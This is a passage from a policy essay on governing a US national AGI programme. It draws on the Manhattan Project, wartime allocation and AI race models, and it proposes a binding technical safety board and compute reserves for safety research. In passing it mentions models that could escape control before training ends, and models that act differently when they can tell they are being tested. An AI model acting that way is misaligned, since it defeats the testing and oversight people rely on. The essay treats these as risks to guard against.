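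This argument for a single gatekeeper does not require the gatekeeper to be wiser than the companies. One equally fallible official would make the mistake 20 per cent of the time. But that official would also wrongly block useful models everywhere at once, including ones that help people defend their computer systems. The argument also gives no reason for the gatekeeper to be the President, since it would work as well with a regulator or an agreement among the companies.

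A gatekeeper for releases would also act too late to prevent some dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that someone could steal or misuse a model that a developer uses only internally, and that a sufficiently powerful model could escape control before its training is finished, which is not a risk with a nuclear weapon in storage.

### A board with the power to refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore puts the main decisions earlier. She takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development under its control, but asks how to make such a project safer if it does. Her central proposal on command is a civilian-led board of technical experts, with an act of Congress making its decisions binding on the project.

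The board would mainly decide whether the project could train a large model with more computing power than any previous model, and whether it could use a trained model internally for particular kinds of research. She suggests checkpoints before and after the main stage of training, before internal use, and whenever the project wants to give a model access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead is safe enough. The work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Smaller and reversible decisions, such as approving a new evaluation method, would need a simple majority.

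Under this proposal, the President could order an immediate halt to training. Junior technical staff could also pause a training run briefly, and there would be channels for people to dissent from their superiors' decisions. After a pause started by staff, the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. This makes it easier to stop training than to resume it, which suits a case where the worst mistakes are irreversible. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, by contrast, is meant to make it easier to go ahead.

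Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board's authority to cover technical safety only. Others would decide how to use the AI or how to negotiate with a rival after a pause. One reason for this limit is to avoid concentrating too much power in a handful of experts. Another, which follows from Sah and Stiglitz, is that a board with no responsibility for beating China would be less exposed to the pressure on everyone else. She admits that technical safety can't be fully separated from the other questions, since worries about a rival could affect how much risk the members tolerate even if nobody intends it.

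Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify how many members the board should have. If it had five and four had to agree, reviewers like the two above would pass 92 per cent of good proposals and under 1 per cent of bad ones. That is much better than either two-person rule at stopping bad proposals, and better than the stricter one at passing good ones. But in the example where a crisis comes one week in four and sways everyone together, the same board would pass 18 per cent of bad proposals overall and 74 per cent of those made during a crisis. Extra members help very little if they all share the same fear. The choice of members therefore matters more than their number, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent organisations such as METR. She also concedes that nobody has settled what counts as expertise in catastrophic AI risk.

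Most of the historical precedents are weaker than Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal. The Interim Committee of 1945, which advised on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy, had a panel of four physicists who were not full members and whose advice was not binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The department must give the board access and answer its recommendations, but can reject them. She finds the closest match in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members make binding rules for civilian reactors.

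A reactor regulator can usually refuse approval without anyone fearing that a rival will win a war as a result. The AI board would face that fear regularly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before the project can train them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. In Aschenbrenner's example, with stolen weights and ambiguous measurements, the board would probably have to refuse while the President wanted to go ahead.

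The law would then favour the board, but a President can also change who sits on it. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members, without giving a cause.

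## Buying speed with parallel work and priority over scarce resources

The head of a crash programme can spend money to save time in three ways. He can pursue several solutions in parallel because nobody knows which will work, start one stage of the work before the previous one is finished, and take scarce supplies ahead of everyone else. Groves did all three. When parallel or overlapping work fails, it usually wastes money, but priority takes supplies from other people, who may need them for the same war.

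### Several attempts at once

Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, each with a 30 per cent chance of working, and each takes a year to try. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Trying them all at once gives a 76 per cent chance of at least one success within the year. Trying them one after another gives the same chance but can take four years. The sequential approach is cheaper, because work stops at the first success, so it takes about 2.5 attempts on average.

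Each further attempt adds less. The first adds 30 percentage points, the second 21, the third 15 and the fourth 10. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that economists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, also found in the 1950s that the value of extra attempts falls rapidly after three or four.

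These figures depend heavily on the solutions succeeding or failing independently. Suppose all four rest on one assumption, which has a 50 per cent chance of being true. If it is true, each solution has a 60 per cent chance of working, and if it is false, none of them works. Each still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49 per cent. A fifth solution of the same kind adds less than one percentage point. A fifth that does not need the assumption raises the total to 59 per cent, even if its own chance of working is only 20 per cent. A programme in this position should look for a different kind of approach, even if that approach is less likely to work than the existing ones.

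### What the Manhattan Project did with its alternatives

Conant argued for parallel work in a letter to Bush in May 1942. Five ways of producing bomb material looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could set any of them back by six months or a year, so anyone who discarded some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

In October 1942 Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for one bomb. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 per cent, but they said within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. His rule was that if one method was good and another was promising, the project should build both.

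At Oak Ridge he built two enormous plants to enrich uranium, raising the share of uranium-235 above the 0.7 per cent found in nature. One separated the isotopes with electromagnets, and the other used gaseous diffusion, forcing uranium gas through porous barriers. Plutonium from reactors was the backup for uranium. At Los Alamos most of the effort went into a "gun" that fired one piece of material into another, while a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, engineers had models of a plutonium gun bomb and an implosion bomb by March 1944 and began testing both with B-29 bombers.

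That spring both routes were in trouble. Neither uranium plant was enriching enough. In April Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor, and its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in the earlier sample, made in a laboratory machine. In a gun-type bomb, this plutonium would start to react before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July it was clear that the project had no workable design for a plutonium bomb and hardly any enriched uranium for its uranium bomb.

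Oppenheimer could reorganise the laboratory around implosion quickly because the small implosion group had already made some progress. He told Groves that work on the plutonium gun should stop immediately, but in a way that let the laboratory return to it during the next month without losing more than a month, because the measurements were new and he thought the scientists might have misread them.

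The project solved the uranium problem differently, by running three separation methods in series. The physicist Philip Abelson had been working for the Navy on thermal diffusion, which uses a temperature difference to separate isotopes. The project's leaders had rejected the method early on as less promising. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it only for a slight enrichment and feeding the product into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant. By April 1945 the uranium was going through thermal diffusion first, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnets.

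As well as running several approaches in parallel, Groves and Oppenheimer moved people between them, combined them and added new ones. Lenfle argues that earlier writers missed this because they saw parallel work as a race in which managers pick a winner. Combining the enrichment methods worked because every plant took in uranium and put out slightly richer uranium, so one could feed another without a redesign. It also required leaders who could see all the approaches and had the power to rearrange them.

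That last condition is the best argument in this history for a single AI programme. The frontier developers already try different things in parallel, but they keep their methods from each other, and nobody can move researchers from one company's failing approach to another's promising one. But the companies all train large models in broadly similar ways, and merging them could leave even less variety. The Manhattan Project is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and it had almost unlimited money. It shows how managers can use parallel approaches, but not how often this works.

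### Knowing which attempt worked

Parallel work is much less useful when it is hard to tell a success from a failure. Suppose the only test available for the same four independent attempts passes every solution that works, but also half of those that don't. At least one solution will almost certainly pass, but a solution that passes has only a 46 per cent chance of working (0.30 divided by 0.65). The programme therefore ends up with a working solution about 45 per cent of the time, not 76. More attempts would barely raise that figure, whereas a test that passed only one bad solution in ten would raise it to 68 per cent.

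Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the Trinity test to show whether a method works, so pursuing four alignment methods in parallel would add less safety than simple arithmetic suggests. The methods may also share an assumption, for instance that a model behaves the same whether or not it can tell it is being tested. Some of the money for additional methods would be better spent on improving the tests.

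### Starting before the last stage is finished

In November 1942 the project's leaders decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from research to full-scale production. At Hanford, DuPont designed and built the plutonium works while scientists were still studying the processes it would use. Groves later wrote that he could "never afford the luxury of awaiting the proof of one step" before starting the next.

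Most project managers now learn to define the goal at the start and divide the work into stages separated by decision gates, where work may continue only if it meets stated conditions. *Lost Roots* (Lenfle and Loch, 2010) traces this habit to the Pentagon of the 1960s under Robert McNamara. The projects credited with founding the discipline in the 1940s and 1950s, it notes, used parallel trials and trial and error because nobody could specify the solution in advance. The paper makes a good case that gates suit familiar work better than new work. But some gates exist to protect people, and an argument about efficiency does not show that a programme can do without those.

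Operation Warp Speed separated the decision to manufacture vaccines early from the decision to release them to the public. Vaccine developers normally finish one phase of trials before starting the next, and build up production only once they expect approval. Warp Speed's companies overlapped the phases, and the government paid for large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, its doses would be thrown away. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not the programme, still decided whether the public could receive a vaccine.

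In October 2020 the FDA asked vaccine makers to follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose. The request effectively ruled out a vaccine before the November election, and President Trump called it a political hit job. The agency authorised the first vaccine on 11 December and a second a week later. Johnson & Johnson's followed in February 2021, while AstraZeneca's never received American authorisation.

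The regulator also caught a mistake that haste had made more likely. A contractor in Baltimore was making the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines in the same factory, and in early 2021 it contaminated a batch large enough for up to 15 million doses. None of it reached the public, because the FDA had not yet authorised the factory.

This kind of overlap is safe when an unapproved product can sit harmlessly in a warehouse. A developer that builds a data centre before anyone knows which model will run there risks only money. But if it uses a new model to write code for the next one before testing is complete, it is already using an unapproved product. To copy Warp Speed, an AI programme would need an outside body to approve models before internal use, much like the board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

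### When everything has top priority

The Manhattan Project's priority rating was too low when Groves took over. Within days he asked Donald Nelson for the right to use the top rating, AAA. Nelson headed the War Production Board, which controlled American industry during the war. According to Groves's memoir, Nelson refused until Groves said he would advise the President to abandon the project because the board would not cooperate.

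The rating was valuable because few others had it. *Defensive War*, part of the US government's official history of its war administration, describes how lower ratings were losing their meaning by then. Officials had started in 1940 with A, B and C, each with ten subdivisions. When the A orders began to crowd each other out, officials added grades such as A-1-a, then AA, then AAA. A contractor with a high rating could also apply it to any material he thought he needed for the job.

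Congress had removed the usual limit on spending, appropriating almost $100 billion for the war within six months. In the first half of 1942 the Army, Navy and other agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts, which was more than the whole economy had produced in its best previous year. Merchant shipbuilders took steel from the Navy, and the Navy took aluminium from aircraft makers. Locomotive factories switched to making tanks even though the country needed locomotives more. A priority rating became only a "hunting license", because holders of top ratings were together entitled to more material than existed.

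Some officers made the shortages worse by asking for things too early. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, describes supply officers trying to finish equipment in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines. *Full Tide of War* expresses surprise at "how passionate, tricky, and ill-balanced men can become" out of loyalty to their own programmes. Each officer was doing his job, which was to get his own tanks or ships built.

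### The feasibility dispute

The board's Planning Committee, a small group under the economist Robert Nathan, had warned in March 1942 that industry could not make everything in the services' combined programmes. The services wanted about $60 billion of production for 1942, against a theoretical maximum of about $40 billion. For 1943 they wanted $115 billion, which the committee judged impossible.

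General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, was furious and recommended that the committee's report be "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". He and other officers thought civilians were protecting civilian comforts. High targets did have some merit. Industry beat the experts' maximum for 1942 by 10 per cent, and Roosevelt had deliberately set goals that many experts thought out of reach, such as 60,000 aircraft in a year.

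The committee answered that an impossible total also determines what gets built. Factories made too much of whatever was easy and too little of whatever was hard, so the services had piles of parts that they could not assemble into usable weapons. After a bitter argument in the autumn, the military conceded that its targets "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production", according to HistoryNet. The Army's programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, about what the Army received.

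The other half of the settlement was the Controlled Materials Plan, which Ferdinand Eberstadt, a vice chairman of the board, announced on 2 November 1942. The board had already tried to allot materials directly to some 30,000 factories, which critics said no central office could manage. Eberstadt's plan controlled only steel, copper and aluminium. It dealt with a small number of "claimant agencies", fourteen by the count in U.S. Naval Institute (1943), including the Army, the Navy and the Office of Civilian Supply.

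Every quarter, each agency submitted a request for the metal it needed. A committee cut the requests to fit the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agency divided this among its contractors, who passed shares on to their own suppliers. The earlier priority ratings had only set the order in which requests were filled, without limiting the total requested. Because allotments could not add up to more metal than there was, a general who wanted more tanks had to decide which of his other programmes to take the metal from.

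The official history credits these controls with extraordinary success, but that is the government judging its own work. The plan took full effect only in July 1943, after output had already risen enormously. The history also says that shortages, persuasion and debate did more than formal controls to bring factory construction into balance. Cutting the total was probably at least as important as the allocation system, because no system could have allocated material that did not exist.

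### What a DX rating would do

The modern version of this power is in the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the current federal procurement rules, DO orders take priority over unrated ones, and DX orders take priority over both. The US-China commission wanted a DX rating for AI in 2024. All DX orders rank equally, but the Commerce Department can issue a directive that overrides even a DX order, according to the regulation's text on LegalFix.

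Suppose a factory makes 100,000 AI chips a month and commercial customers have booked all of them. A DX order for 30,000 goes ahead of theirs, and the factory's suppliers must also prioritise parts for that order. If three DX programmes each need 50,000 chips, their equal ratings don't determine who gets them, so someone has to allocate the supply, as Eberstadt's committee did. The Pentagon has usually kept its list of DX programmes short for this reason.

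The same part of the Act lets the President allocate materials. According to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must first find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A House bill would also require a declared emergency or disaster. Most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, after Congress had extended them by only eight months the previous December. Federal agencies were still acting under the law that autumn. In December the Interior Department issued rules for rated energy orders, which companies must accept with some exceptions. Wilful violations are a crime, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures*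 (2026).

The biggest limit on using a DX rating for AI chips is that it does not bind foreign factories. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and South Korean companies make much of their memory. Washington could order Nvidia, which designs the chips, to supply the government first, but that would mostly take chips from other American buyers, including the frontier developers and cloud companies that Aschenbrenner expects to join the project. A DX rating would therefore be more useful for concentrating chips in one programme than for increasing the supply.

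### Electricity

Data centres are already competing for power in a way that resembles 1942. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) examines PJM, the electricity market that serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Developers plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centres there, equal to about 30 per cent of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. Nobody knows how much of this planned capacity is real, because a developer may take the same project to several utilities before choosing a site, and federal regulators have warned that forecasters may count it more than once.

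Customers pay for those forecasts, because PJM buys capacity up to three years ahead. Its independent monitor calculated that removing data centres from the forecast would have cut one auction's revenue of about $16.4 billion by $6.5 billion. Data centres that were not yet running accounted for $6.2 billion of that cut. Sofi warns against reading too much into the figure, since the auction had a price floor and ceiling and the calculation holds supply largely fixed. But it suggests that a request for power can be expensive for other people even if nobody builds the data centre.

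PJM now screens large requests for duplicates and for projects unlikely to go ahead, a small version of what Nathan's economists did. But PJM cannot settle the whole question, because federal regulators and grid operators govern the wholesale market while states largely control retail prices. Sofi finds no institution with authority over both. New York's governor responded to the same uncertainty by halting new hyperscale data centres for a year.

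A DX rating might get a transformer delivered sooner, but a data centre also needs a grid connection and enough generation to supply it. Dajani (2026) points out in *Data Center Power Under BAAJA* that even an early place in a utility's queue does not guarantee power. The same region contains half of America's aluminium capacity, 55 per cent of its titanium capacity and 31 per cent of its steel capacity. In a war, those factories would need more electricity to make munitions. Putting AI first could then slow weapons production, much as building merchant ships took steel from the Navy.

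So far Washington has mostly used money. In April 2026 President Trump declared grid equipment and large energy projects essential to national defence, which allowed subsidies and government purchases. By October the Energy Department was using Defense Production Act funds to get more out of the existing grid (Boudreau, 2026, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*). That month Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money under the Act going to Republican-backed projects, most recently a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Some of these projects may well help national defence, but the label becomes less useful for choosing between projects as the government applies it to more of them, which is how the A ratings lost their value.

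Data centres do not have first claim on electricity in an emergency. A US order in October 2026 allowed an electricity distributor to move large customers onto back-up power to prevent blackouts (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

### Sharing computing power with safety research

Inside a frontier developer, teams compete for the same chips. Some serve customers, some train the next model, and some run experiments, including those that test whether a model is safe. In February 2025 Altman said OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the chips used for AI, and the company staggered the release of a new model. Later that year Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research and experiments. Safety researchers therefore compete for chips with other researchers as well as with paying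 customers.

In July 2023 OpenAI tried to guarantee computing power for safety research by promising a new alignment team 20 per cent of what it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team broke up in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

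The promise was weaker than a wartime allotment. It covered only computing power secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. The company published no quarterly schedule, so outsiders could not tell in any given month whether the team was getting its share. The managers who decided on the team's requests also had products to launch, whereas claimants under the Controlled Materials Plan argued for their programmes before a committee whose job was to balance all of them.

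An AI programme could copy that arrangement. Each quarter it would add up the available computing power, reserve a fixed amount for safety research, and have someone who does not lead capability work settle disputes. The reserve would have to cover work that needs a lot of computing power, such as repeating tests on the largest models. Otherwise the safety team would have enough only for small experiments and not for the ones that matter most.

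Deciding what counts as safety research is harder. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some respects, but also a better product. If safety work has a protected share of resources, every team has a reason to describe its project as safety work, just as every supply officer in 1942 had a reason to call his order urgent.

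## Deciding whether to wait when a rival may be close

All these methods save time. In Aschenbrenner's example, alignment results are ambiguous, there is a report of stolen weights, and the programme's leaders have to decide whether to give up three months of the saved time by delaying the next training run. *Situational Awareness* describes such a delay as a way to "spend some of our lead", but gives no rule for when it is worthwhile. A small model shows what the answer depends on.

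### A toy model of the delay

Suppose the programme and one rival are both trying to build superintelligence, and only the first to finish matters. Let c be the chance that the rival finishes first. Let r be the chance that the programme's system causes a catastrophe if the programme wins, and s the same chance for the rival's system. Finally, let v be the cost of the rival winning safely, as a share of the cost of a catastrophe. If v is 0, the leaders do not mind losing to a careful rival. If v is 1, they think it would be as bad as a catastrophe. Then:

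expected loss = (1 − c)r + c[s + (1 − s)v]

The first part covers the case where the programme wins and its system goes wrong. The second covers the case where the rival wins, and either the rival's system goes wrong or the programme's leaders have to live with the rival's victory.

In this invented example, r and c are each 10 per cent and s is 15 per cent if the programme goes ahead now. Waiting three months cuts r to 6 per cent but raises c to 25 per cent.

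- Going ahead: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (0.15 + 0.85v) = 0.105 + 0.085v
- Waiting: 0.75 × 0.06 + 0.25 × (0.15 + 0.85v) = 0.0825 + 0.2125v

Waiting and going ahead are equally bad when v, the badness of a safe Chinese victory relative to a catastrophe, is about 0.18. A leader who thinks such a victory would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe should wait, and one who thinks it would be half as bad should go ahead. These leaders could agree about every measurement and intelligence report and still disagree about the delay, because v is a value judgement.

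Changing the leaders' beliefs about the rival, and nothing else, moves the break-even point a long way.

| Belief about the rival | c if the programme goes ahead | c if it waits | s | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no rival | 0% | 0% | – | always |
| Well behind | 10% | 15% | 15% | v is below 0.74 |
| Original example | 10% | 25% | 15% | v is below 0.18 |
| Very close | 10% | 40% | 15% | v is below 0.04 |
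| As in the original, but more careful | 10% | 25% | 5% | v is below 0.26 |
| As in the original, but reckless | 10% | 25% | 30% | never |

In the last row, waiting makes the programme's own system safer but gives a much more dangerous developer a better chance of finishing first. These effects cancel out even if v is 0. Waiting must also improve safety enough to justify the delay. With the original beliefs about the rival, it is never worthwhile if it leaves r at 9 per cent or more.

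The report of stolen weights matters because it changes c. Suppose that, if the report is true, the rival has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first if the leaders go ahead and a 55 per cent chance if they wait, and that the leaders set v at 0.1. They should then go ahead if the report is true and wait if it is false. If they think it equally likely to be true or false, they should go ahead, because the expected loss is 12.7 per cent of a catastrophe, compared with 13.0 per cent if they wait. Finding out the truth before deciding would reduce the expected loss to 12.2 per cent, and that reduction of half a percentage point would justify a great deal of spying.

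The model leaves out a lot, including any change in the rival's behaviour. It also assumes that the leaders know r, but in Aschenbrenner's example they no longer understand their own system. It is mainly useful for separating disagreements about the rival from disagreements about the AI.

### Two mistaken beliefs about a rival

The people who started the Manhattan Project thought Germany might well finish first. A German chemist had discovered fission in December 1938, and the German war office had a secret nuclear project within months. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale bomb programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the labour and raw materials.

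Groves took charge of the American project three months later. According to figures in Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the United States spent about $15 million in its first three years of atomic work and $1.8 billion in the next three. Nearly all of this spending therefore came after its rival had dropped out of the race.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942, when it would have been reckless to assume that Hitler had given up on one, but it became less reasonable as evidence came in. By early 1944, British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large bomb programme. Groves wanted proof, and his investigators found it that November among a physicist's papers in Strasbourg. By then the target had shifted to Japan, and the discovery did not slow the work.

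American officials made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November the Gaither Report, by a committee of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower of a coming "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

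Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at RAND. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls that he and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. In 1961 he learned that the latest intelligence had found four Soviet missiles, against about 40 American ones. The Soviet leadership had decided in 1958 not to build a large force. By the time the Americans learned they were ahead, they had already sped up their own missile programme to catch up.

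The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The highest American estimates came from the Air Force, which would get any missiles built in response. Leaders of an AI programme would have to allow for exaggeration from both sides. A rival government may overstate its progress to look strong, and an American company that wants money or lighter regulation has reason to overstate the rival's progress too.

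Rivals can also be closer than they look. After the war, many American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade or more to build a bomb. It took four years, with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. The lesson is to spend heavily on finding out how close a rival is, and to change course in response to the findings.

That is partly easier with AI, because anyone can test a Chinese model once its developer has released it. But the most capable systems, which matter most for c, may be unreleased. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 unanswered research questions, including how to measure the American lead and how a national project could recognise that its own strategy was too dangerous. In November 2026 Amodei said that American frontier companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym,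 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A three-month delay would use up a quarter of a 12-month lead and half of a six-month one.

### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project also faced a question about r. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a group of physicists to study possible bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before reached on Earth. In theory, the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The hydrogen in the oceans might also fuse and burn in this way.

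Some of the group did not take this seriously, but Oppenheimer did, and he told Arthur Compton, the physicist who supervised his work. Ord writes that Compton later recalled thinking it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity. In the toy model's terms, Compton thought the catastrophe was far worse than even a Nazi victory, so he would accept almost no risk of catastrophe to prevent a Nazi victory.

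The physicists could check the danger with a calculation. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses energy as radiation, so the fire can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon found that Teller's assumptions were much too pessimistic. With better assumptions, the loss was always larger than the gain, and Teller agreed. He, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. They concluded that a spreading reaction was unlikely at any temperature. They also wrote that further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

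The project's own scientists judged the remaining risk acceptable. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and Ord points out that they wanted the bomb to work, which made them vulnerable to motivated reasoning. He also questions whether a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide this for the whole world. In an interview published in 1959, Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been higher than about three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account because he thought the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible.

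The bombs did not ignite the atmosphere, but Ord is not sure the scientists' confidence was justified. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its scientists expected to yield 5 megatons. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other form, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a reassuring calculation contains a serious mistake, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the possibility of a mistake alone creates a risk of ten in a million. That is more than three times Compton's limit, even if the calculation itself gives a much smaller risk.

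Predicting the size of an explosion is harder than showing that a fire cannot spread, so Castle Bravo is weaker evidence about the earlier calculation than it first appears. But it shows that a whole laboratory can share one wrong assumption. Ord suggests that, even in secret, the project could have had a "red team" make the strongest case for stopping and a separate group of physicists work on the problem without seeing the first group's answer.

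The Germans had a similar worry about an uncontrolled chain reaction. Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star. If Teller had been right, a German bomb would have killed Americans too, so the Allies could not have removed the danger just by giving up their own bomb.

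Compton's group was lucky that the check caused almost no delay, because no bomb existed yet, and that established physics could answer the question. Alignment researchers have no equation for predicting whether a superintelligence will stay under control. The best available figures come from surveys of opinion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes 15 per cent from these surveys as the chance of catastrophe when a state races, which is 50,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million. The 15 per cent may be far too high or too low, but nobody has done a calculation that would bring it near that limit.

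### How the rival responds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when every competitor adjusts its caution to the others. Each team has some ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. The teams' "enmity" towards each other is the same quantity as v. At 0 they do not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

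When all the teams can see each other's ability, the most able team always wins, and its level of precaution equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its precaution is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The leader settles at this level because the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its precautions below the leader's by at least the size of the lead. Once the leader has cut its own precautions this far, the runner-up would rather lose than take the risk that winning requires.

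If two teams have an enmity of 1 and abilities anywhere from 0 to 2, and neither knows even its own ability, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. The formulas give 33 per cent if each team knows only its own ability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Halving the enmity reduces the 42 per cent figure to 23 per cent, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 67 per cent.

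In the model, information makes things worse overall because teams that learn they are neck and neck become less careful, and this harm outweighs the benefit when a team learns it is far ahead. Better information would have helped with the missile gap because American officials in 1960 would have learned that their rival was far behind, and a leader with a large lead can be more careful. The model's safest case is the one in which nobody knows their own ability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, but it no longer is, since developers routinely publish their models' scores on shared tests.

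In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the two main assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, a rational rival would treat an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Katzke and Futerman argue that the project's advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise keep up, and in theory that is when losing control is most likely. An AI able to defeat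 a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. Even if the project kept control, whoever commanded the system would probably have too much power at home for democratic checks to survive.

They allow that a rival might not attack if it thought it could still win, but that requires a close race. Combined with the 2013 model, this means that a large lead gives the leader time to be careful but also gives the rival a reason to attack. A small lead makes an attack less likely but encourages both sides to cut corners.

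Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The toy model can produce either dilemma. Suppose c stays at 10 per cent, r falls to 6 and s falls to 9 if both sides wait. If only the rival waits, s also falls to 9 per cent but c falls to 4. The leader's expected losses, as percentages of a catastrophe, are then as follows.

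| | v = 0.5 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 14.8 | 19.0 |
| Leader waits, rival races | 18.9 | 29.5 |
| Leader races, rival waits | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| Both wait | 10.9 | 15.4 |

When v is 0.5, the leader does best by waiting if the rival waits and racing if it races, so the leader faces a trust dilemma. When v is 1, the leader does better by racing whatever the rival does, although it would still be better off if both waited than if both raced. With these numbers, racing becomes the leader's better response to a rival that waits when v is above about 0.67.

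This is a difficulty for Katzke and Futerman, because a decisive military advantage for the rival would push v towards 1. They can reply that the same advantage makes an uncontrolled system more dangerous, and that the toy model treats a safe American victory as harmless, though they argue it might end American democracy. Both points favour restraint, but someone who thinks the risk of losing control is tiny and trusts American institutions to survive will still not accept that conclusion. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they do not resolve that disagreement.

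A more practical problem with their solution is that an agreement would be hard to verify. They think states could do it because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. But in 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence are selling their models to millions of customers and training new ones in the same data centres. An inspector could count chips and measure electricity, but would find it much harder to tell a forbidden training run from the next commercial product.

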